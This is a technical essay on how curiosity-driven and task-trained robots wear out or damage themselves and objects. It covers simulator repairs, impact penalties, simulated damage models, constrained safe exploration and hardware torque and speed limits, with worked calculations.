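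Robots that learn tasks also lose objects. In a small workspace, a robot may throw the object it needs out of reach, and then somebody has to fetch it. In one project a person kept returning a hockey puck to its place, and in another a person carried a walking robot back to its starting point. Both projects stopped before reaching 1,000 trials because these people began to get back pain.

Throwing things off the table is therefore not special to curious agents. A robot with a task can do it by accident.

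### Whether curiosity increased harmful contact

None of these studies measured whether curiosity led to more harmful contact than random movement or task learning did. The question has two parts, which a simple product separates:

harmful contacts per action = contacts per action × share of contacts that do harm

On the Sawyer robot, the curious agent made about four times as many contacts per action as a random one. Harm per action would also rise fourfold if those contacts were as risky as random ones, and would fall only if they were less than a quarter as risky. Nobody measured what share of contacts did harm, and that share could be higher or lower for the curious agent. For example, an agent that has learned where objects are may hit the bare table less often but push awkward objects more.

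The answer also depends on what "random" means. The random agents on Sawyer and Poppy chose among movements that were already fairly safe. Other researchers add random noise to the motor commands at every step. Ibarz and colleagues say that this causes jerky motion that may damage the gearbox and motors, and they call it unsafe to run on a robot. In *Domain Curiosity*, Arndt, Struckmeier and Kyrki (2021) trained a curious controller in simulation before running it on a real arm. They also say that safety on hardware rules out random policies. A curious agent that makes smooth, deliberate movements might well be gentler than an agent that adds such noise, even if it touches far more things.

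A task reward can produce even more contact than curiosity if the task requires touching objects. One trained grasping system that Ibarz and colleagues describe succeeded in 96% of its attempts, so it touched an object at least that often. This percentage isn't directly comparable with Sawyer's, because the two systems worked under different conditions.

The agents more plausibly differ in which contacts they repeat. A grasping agent gains by finding a grip that works and reusing it. The curious iCub repeated the movements that hadn't ended where it predicted, which were the ones near its physical limits. If that pattern is general, curious robots may suffer less from steady fingertip wear and more from unusual loads at the edges of their range, but one robot with a protective layer isn't enough to establish this.

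Total wear also depends on the length of training. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), agents without a curiosity reward eventually reached a success rate of about 81%, but only after twice as much training as the fully curious agents had. That result concerns learning speed rather than wear, but on a physical robot, halving the number of movements would offset a doubling of the wear from each one.

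All four hardware experiments date from 2019 or earlier, and none used a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) to suggest what the robot should try next. Such a model could make exploration gentler, because it has learned what people normally do with a mug or a drawer. It could also suggest actions that are easy for a person but too demanding for a small gripper. The four experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

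### Why a clean record is hard to read

No team reported a curious robot breaking itself in these four experiments. This is somewhat reassuring, but each team had removed most of the ways a robot could have done so.

| Robot | Running time | Restrictions | What they made unlikely or impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBO | Nearly a day per run | No walking, preset movements, play mat | Falls, collisions with furniture |
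| iCub | About 12 and 50 hours | Repelling forces near limits and obstacles | Broken cables, full-speed impacts |
| Poppy | About 10 hours per run | Joint ranges, smooth movements, return to rest | Self-collisions, sudden jerks |
| Sawyer | Fewer than 1,000 attempts to learn contact | Choice of place, direction and push or grasp only | Deliberately harder or faster blows |

These precautions were sensible, and running the iCub without its protective layer would have been reckless. Because of them, though, the experiments tested a curious agent together with its restraints. The iCub's layer worked well enough that no cables broke in 62 hours, but we can't infer from this what the agent would have done to the cables without it.

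Human supervision was another restraint. According to Ibarz and colleagues, most robot-learning experiments have had one person closely watching one robot, ready to stop it if it became unsafe. Researchers might not report these stops, or cheap parts they replaced during an experiment.

The running times are also short. Suppose that breakages happen at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in 62 hours is

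e^(−62·λ)

The probability of no breakages in 62 hours is still 5% when λ is about 0.048 per hour, or one breakage every 21 hours. So even if the iCub's record is complete, it can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a robot that breaks roughly once a day. Wear also doesn't happen at a constant rate. A gear can run for 62 hours without trouble and fail after 600.

The iCub's protective layer already calculated a repelling force whenever the arm came too close to a limit or an obstacle. A log of those forces would have shown how often each agent did this and how fast the arm was moving. The random and least-tried agents ran on the same robot, so comparing their logs with the curious agent's would have come close to answering the question without breaking anything. The paper reports only how many times each agent tried each action.

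## Methods against simulator exploits and methods against damage

The iCub's protective layer kept its cables intact but didn't correct any errors in a physics simulator. Conversely, a team could repair every fault in its simulator and still train a curious robot to slam its hand on the table, because slamming doesn't depend on simulator errors. Repairs make a robot safer by exposing collisions that the faulty simulator hid, but they don't make collisions less interesting to the agent.

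### Repairs to the simulator

| Repair | What it blocks | Cost in exploration | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller time steps | Late-detected contacts, energy from integration | Fewer attempts for the same computing time | Wrong friction, shape or mass |
| Better contact models | False pushes, creep, unstable grips | Slower steps, more tuning | Real impacts of any strength |
| Penetration checks | Clipping, lifting an object from inside | Lost episodes, some of them nearly right | Exploits without overlap, such as box surfing |
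| Energy checks | Launches, drifting on vibrations | A tolerance to tune, with false alarms if it is too tight | Slow clipping |
| Several simulators | Tricks that work in only one engine | More computing, and loss of real behaviours that one engine gets wrong | Errors that all the engines share |

Halving the time step doubles the number of steps in each simulated second, so a grasp search that could run 400,000 attempts might have to stop at 200,000 with the same amount of computation.

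Penetration checks have good experimental support. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, trained a simulated arm to push pegs into holes about half a millimetre wider than the pegs. They warn that agents can exploit inaccurate collisions to earn reward. In every episode, their software sampled 1,000 points on and inside the peg and found the greatest depth d at which any of them overlapped the socket. It discarded episodes with more than 1 mm of overlap and multiplied the reward from the others by

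w = 1 − tanh(d/ε)

This weight is 1 when nothing overlaps and falls towards zero as the overlap deepens, at a rate set by ε. With both rules, the arm succeeded in 85% to 88% of its tests, depending on how much overlap the team allowed in a success. With only one rule or neither, it succeeded in less than 40%. Avoiding false physics therefore also helped the arm learn the task. The complete system succeeded in 83% to 99% of its attempts over 600 real trials, but the team compared the overlap rules only in simulation, so it is unknown how much they contributed to that result.

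In an engine with springy contacts, a limit on overlap also limits force. At a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, a 1 mm limit corresponds to 50 newtons, so the filter would discard many hard pushes along with the false ones. A stiffer contact model weakens this protection, because at 5 million newtons per metre the same filter would accept a blow of 5,000 newtons.

An energy check compares the total before and after each step:

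E_after ≤ E_before + work done by the motors

In the 20 m launch, the body hit the floor with 12.5 joules and left with 200, so even a crude version of this rule would reject it. But the rule detects only energy gains, so it would accept a landing in which the body stops abruptly and loses all 12.5 joules, even though absorbing that energy could damage a fragile part.

The last repair in the table is to train in several engines at once. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, trained a simulated humanoid in Isaac Gym, Isaac Sim and Genesis in parallel. This varies the contact solver, which ordinary domain randomisation leaves unchanged. They then tested the controller in MuJoCo, an engine not used in its training. Mixed training raised the success rate at copying reference movements by 52.8% compared with training in Isaac Sim alone, and the controllers also ran on a real Unitree G1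 humanoid without further training.

Lei and colleagues also prove that a mixture of engines can have a smaller reality gap than any of its members, but the proof assumes that real physics is closer to some blend of the engines than to any single one. That assumption seems plausible for friction, but it can't be true of an effect that every engine leaves out.

A novelty search could use the engines as a filter by scoring each behaviour on its least novel result. A launch to 20.4 m in one engine and 1.3 m in two others would then count as 1.3 m. But mixing engines could give an agent with a prediction-error reward more reason to seek contact. If the agent can't tell which engine it is in, the same tap has three different outcomes, and the contacts whose outcomes differ most between engines stay hard to predict.

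### What accurate physics leaves unchanged

Once a repair removes the false launch from the earlier archive of bounces, the most novel behaviour left is the landing with no rebound, in which the body and floor absorb all the energy of the fall.

Ensemble disagreement has the same problem, because a tumbling block stays hard to predict even with a perfect contact solver.

Better transfer can even lead to more hard impacts on the robot. Choosing robust grasps nearly doubled the transfer rate on one real arm, and choosing among ways of hitting a table by the same method would presumably find those that reliably hit it in reality too.

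Clipping is the main case where a repair directly prevents damage, because the agent can then learn in simulation that a path is blocked.

The repairs also leave out slow damage. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators typically don't capture wear, which changes a robot's stiffness and the play in its joints, or the effect of temperature on its motors and sensors.

### Curiosity about pain

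An obvious remedy is to subtract reward for hard contact. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a five-fingered robot hand with 20 motors. Tendons move its fingers, which makes it prone to wear. They defined an impact m as the increase in force on a fingertip from one time step to the next:

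m = max(0, f(t+1) − f(t))

The penalty for each fingertip was

penalty = m / (1 + e^(−2·(m − 2)))

The penalty is close to zero for a small impact and about equal to the impact's size in newtons for a large one. A jump from 0 to 5 newtons in one step adds a penalty of about 5.0, while reaching 5 newtons in five steps of 1 newton adds 0.6 in total.

The task was to press a block with more than 5 newtons of force, for a reward of 1. A slow press was worthwhile because the reward exceeded the penalty of 0.6, but agents trained in simulation with the task reward and the penalty never discovered the slow press. They were penalized for clumsy early contacts before they had ever earned the task reward, so they learned to avoid touching anything.

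Adding ordinary curiosity didn't solve this problem. The team used five predictive networks to reward the agent for surprise about the hand's next joint and touch-sensor readings. With the penalty in place, the agent earned this reward by moving the hand into interesting poses and rarely touched the block.

Huang and colleagues then made the agent curious about the penalty itself. Another set of five networks predicted how large the penalty would be, and the agent earned reward when the prediction was poor. Whenever there was a penalty, the combined reward was

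r = w·surprise − (1 − w)·penalty

The weight w is close to 1 for small penalties and close to 0 for large ones. Without it, a violent blow could be worthwhile if it was surprising enough. The weight lets the agent learn a lot about light contacts, but the agent only needs to know that heavy ones are bad.

The researchers also removed the task reward to see how the hand explored. These are the largest impacts in a typical simulated episode, leaving out episodes with no impact:

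| Reward | Largest impact | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surprise | 5 to 15 N | Forceful contact |
| Ordinary surprise and penalty | 0 to 5 N | Varied poses, little touching |
| Surprise about the penalty, and penalty | 0 to 5 N | Gentle touching |

In the pressing task, agents that were curious about the penalty learned as quickly as agents with no penalty, and pressed more gently. In a harder version, any impact above 3 newtons "broke" a fragile block and ended the episode with a negative reward. Agents with only the task reward broke the block a few times and then avoided it, while agents that were curious about the penalty again did best.

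Huang and colleagues repeated both tasks on the real hand, with a foam block on a force sensor and three training runs per method. Curiosity about the penalty led to the fastest learning and the most consistent success with the fragile block. In the ordinary pressing task, it also produced lower impacts than the task reward alone. The team shows the real impacts as histograms, without an average.

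Two of their comparison agents, one acting at random and one with a standard prediction-error reward, sometimes struck the real block, often with impacts above 5 newtons. This is rare direct evidence of how hard a curious agent hits things on real hardware, but it gives no reason to think that curious agents are rougher than random ones.

The method limits exploration. Raising the penalty at which w starts to fall makes tasks easier to learn but leads to harder impacts on average. Lowering it would also keep the agent from learning about firm but harmless contacts, such as pressing on a steel block.

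The penalty also stays small when force builds up slowly. At the hand's 20 control steps per second, a finger that adds 1 newton per step would reach 100 newtons in five seconds, if its motor were strong enough. The total penalty would be about 12, the same as for a single jump of 12 newtons. The sensors are only on the fingertips, so a knock to a knuckle adds no penalty. On a real hand, the agent also needs data from some hard impacts before it can predict them.

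### Damage as lost health

A more general approach is to let simulated objects break. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) adds a damage calculation to two household-task simulators, OmniGibson and RoboCasa. Every part of every object, including the robot, starts with a health of 100, and an object's overall health equals that of its most damaged part.

For mechanical damage, the software divides the contact forces on a part into those along its acceleration, F∥, and those at right angles to it, F⊥. A dropped glass that hits the floor mostly experiences the first kind, and an egg in a tight grip the second. The damage in each time step is

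load = α·F∥ + β·F⊥
damage = Λ·max(load − threshold, 0)

The user chooses α, β, Λ and the threshold to suit the material. If a cup has α and β of 1, a threshold of 50 newtons and a Λ of 0.5, it loses 10 points per step under a load of 70 newtons and none under a load of 49 newtons.

Heat and liquid follow the same pattern:

heat damage = Λ·(temperature − safe maximum)
liquid damage = Λ·max(liquid particles touching the part − tolerated number, 0)

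A similar rule covers cold. Only OmniGibson simulates the temperatures and liquids these formulas use. A laptop would have a low tolerance for liquid, so it would lose health quickly in a spill. A saucepan would have a high safe temperature.

Simulator repairs matter here as well, because health depends on the simulated forces. A false push from an overlap correction would count as damage, while the formula would omit damage from any collision the engine missed. As written, the formula deducts damage at every time step, so halving the time step would roughly double the damage from a steady squeeze unless the user also halved Λ.

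Subtracting damage from the task reward greatly increased the rate of safe success in simulation. An agent trained from scratch to place a plate did so safely in over 80% of attempts, compared with almost none under the task reward alone. In another task, the safe success rate of a pre-trained controller that moved a glass of water rose from 20% to 100%.

For the real-world test, the team used imitation learning, in which a controller learns to copy human demonstrations. One controller learned from people who saw no health information while working in the simulator. The other learned from a larger mixed set, after software had removed every demonstration in which an object's health fell below 95. Each controller then ran a real Franka Panda arm in ten trials of shelving a cereal box near fragile objects and ten trials of pouring water near a laptop.

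| Result over 20 real trials | No health information | Damaging demonstrations removed |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 70% | 75% |
| Completed it safely | 5% | 65% |
| Behaved unsafely | 75% | 15% |

Unsafe behaviour fell from 15 trials to 3, too large a drop to be luck, and the arm completed the tasks about as often. But neither controller sought novelty. The team also judged safety by what they could see, such as a toppled bottle or water on the laptop, so the trials did not measure wear on the arm.

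A novelty-seeking agent could use the same damage penalty, but the damage signal should stay out of its measure of novelty. Balaji and colleagues let users add health to what the agent observes. If health also entered a novelty search's behaviour descriptor, or the readings that a curious agent tries to predict, a broken glass would count as a new outcome and earn reward.

A strong penalty could also stop a curious agent from touching things, as it did with the Shadow Hand. Damage that the formulas leave out or get wrong would remain a problem. Balaji and colleagues describe their damage models as approximations, and someone has to set the values for each object by hand, but a robot in a real kitchen would encounter many objects that nobody had set values for.

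### Exploring only where the worst case is acceptable

If harm is only penalized, an agent can still gain by slamming into something when the curiosity reward exceeds the penalty. A constraint limits harm however large that reward is. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) combines such a constraint with a curiosity reward based on model uncertainty.

Their agent learns a model of how the world responds to its actions, with an estimate σ of the uncertainty in each prediction. Many versions of the world are consistent with the data so far. The agent considers a policy π safe only if its expected total cost J stays within a budget d in every one of these versions f. Among the safe policies, it picks the one with the most uncertainty:

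maximise the expected sum of σ(s, a)
subject to: the largest J(π, f) over all plausible f ≤ d

A simplified example uses five models that predict the peak force of a push, with a limit of 100 newtons:

| Push | Lowest prediction | Highest prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 18 N | 22 N | 4 N |
| Firm | 40 N | 80 N | 40 N |
| Brisk | 60 N | 130 N | 70 N |
| Slam | 60 N | 400 N | 340 N |

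An agent using ordinary ensemble disagreement would choose the slam. With ActSafe, it would choose the firm push, which is the most uncertain action whose worst prediction is under the limit. Data from firm pushes might then narrow the predicted range for a brisk push to between 80 and 95 newtons, so the agent could try that too. The set of safe actions expands at its edge in this way. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent stops exploring and pursues its task under the same limit.

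As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within the budget in every episode and finds a nearly optimal safe policy in finite time. The proof requires at least one safe policy to start from, a model with reliable uncertainty estimates, and dynamics in which a small change in the action causes only a limited change in the result. The last assumption is very hard to satisfy during contact, because a difference of a millimetre can decide whether a finger misses an object or hits it.

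In simulated tests on a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the agent explored for ten episodes without breaking the safety limits. A version that relied on its average prediction broke them, as did an agent that explored without constraints. The careful agent ended with a lower task reward because it ruled out everything that might be unsafe.

Learning from camera images was harder. An untrained neural network cannot predict which actions are dangerous, so the team gave every agent a warm-up of 200,000 steps with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. Afterwards ActSafe broke its limits much less than the other methods, but it still broke them sometimes. The warm-up was under 5% of the training data, but it would take almost three hours on a robot that acts 20 times a second, and the robot could break a finger in the first minute. As and colleagues suggest collecting these data under supervision or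 starting from a simulator, though using a simulator brings back the reality gap.

Two successors have worked on hardware. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), a small race car learned to drive to a goal behind tyres, starting with a cautious driving policy from a simulator. The cautious policy took over whenever the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast of future cost reached the budget. Over five training runs, the car always stayed within its budget and roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward.

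In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier methods as too conservative. Their method checks each policy against a limited number of sampled models and forces the agent to explore only when its preferred behaviour would provide too little information. They limited the kinetic energy that a race car lost in collisions, which is close to what matters for damage. After learning from recorded real drives, the car stayed within the limit in three training runs. Enforcing the limit only on the average prediction led to greater energy losses.

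Both cars had to avoid touching the tyres. A robot arm that handles objects can't treat all contact as failure, so its constraint has to distinguish grasping an object from hitting it.

The budget in these three methods also applies to an average. If a broken finger costs 100 and the budget is 1 per episode, a policy with a 1% chance of breaking the finger in each episode stays within the budget, even though the finger will probably break within 100 episodes. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a related method to limits on the probability of a violation. Its controllers were trained in simulation and ran on a real humanoid and a small drone. A limit on probability gives more information about rare accidents, but the designer still has to choose an acceptable probability.

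Safe exploration also has to leave room to recover. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) points out that an agent can't stay safe by stopping just before an unsafe state. An arm that moves towards a table at 1 metre per second and brakes at 10 metres per second squared needs 5 cm to stop, so it will hit the table if it starts braking 1 cm away.

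### Torque, speed and force limits

Hardware limits need no learned model, so they work from the first movement. Aljalbout and colleagues report that most motor drivers cap current and voltage. A cap on current limits torque, which limits how hard the arm can push. A shoulder motor limited to 30 newton-metres can press with at most 50 newtons at a gripper 60 cm away.

That doesn't limit the force of an impact, because most of that force comes from the arm's existing motion. In the earlier calculation, a 5 kg mass moving at 1 metre per second hit a surface with a peak force of 500 newtons, with no push from the motors. To keep that peak below 100 newtons, the arm would have to move slower than 0.2 metres per second. On a surface 100 times stiffer, the limit would be 0.02 metres per second.

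A force limit stops the arm when a sensor measures too much force, which works well for a slow squeeze. In the same impact, however, the force peaks after about 16 milliseconds, or less than 2 on the stiffer surface. A controller that checks its sensors every 50 milliseconds could miss the whole impact.

These limits are a blunt way to restrict exploration. Huang and colleagues object that a torque limit must allow the torque needed at the most demanding moment of a task, such as hammering a nail, so it also allows that much the rest of the time. Speed limits are just as crude. A robot limited to 0.2 metres per second would never discover throwing, because an object released upwards at that speed rises 2 mm.

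Robots may also have virtual walls, which are software boundaries that the arm can't cross. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that controllers often train without such safety mechanisms and then fail to react properly when one intervenes. A curious agent might even get reward for triggering the intervention. The iCub kept returning to its cable limits, although the protective layer made those movements safe. A robot that repeatedly runs into a virtual wall will wear the same joints each time.

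### Wear that stays within every limit

Fast twitching wears a robot's gears even when it stays within all of these limits. A part that swings half a centimetre to either side five times a second reaches about 0.16 metres per second, which is under the strict limit above. It touches nothing, so it incurs no impact penalty and no object loses health.

Common penalties on movement would discourage fast twitching. Aljalbout and colleagues list penalties for large actions, for sudden changes between consecutive actions, and for high speed, acceleration or power loss. These penalties also discourage quick corrections, which an agent may need to catch a slipping object.

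Wear from gentle contact is harder to prevent. The finger wear that made one grasping robot's gripper less reliable presumably resulted from hundreds of ordinary grips. A reward for orderly arrangements, which made simulated play calmer, wouldn't prevent this either, since building a tower also takes many grips. To limit such wear, a robot would need a running total that increases slightly with even a light grip. Huang and colleagues suggest penalising total force or motor torque as well as impact, which would come closer to this.

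Someone would still have to decide how heavily to penalize each newton of force. Huang and colleagues say that their acceptability curve should ideally reflect the probability of damage and could be learned from cases of actual damage. They chose the curve by hand because they didn't have enough of those cases.
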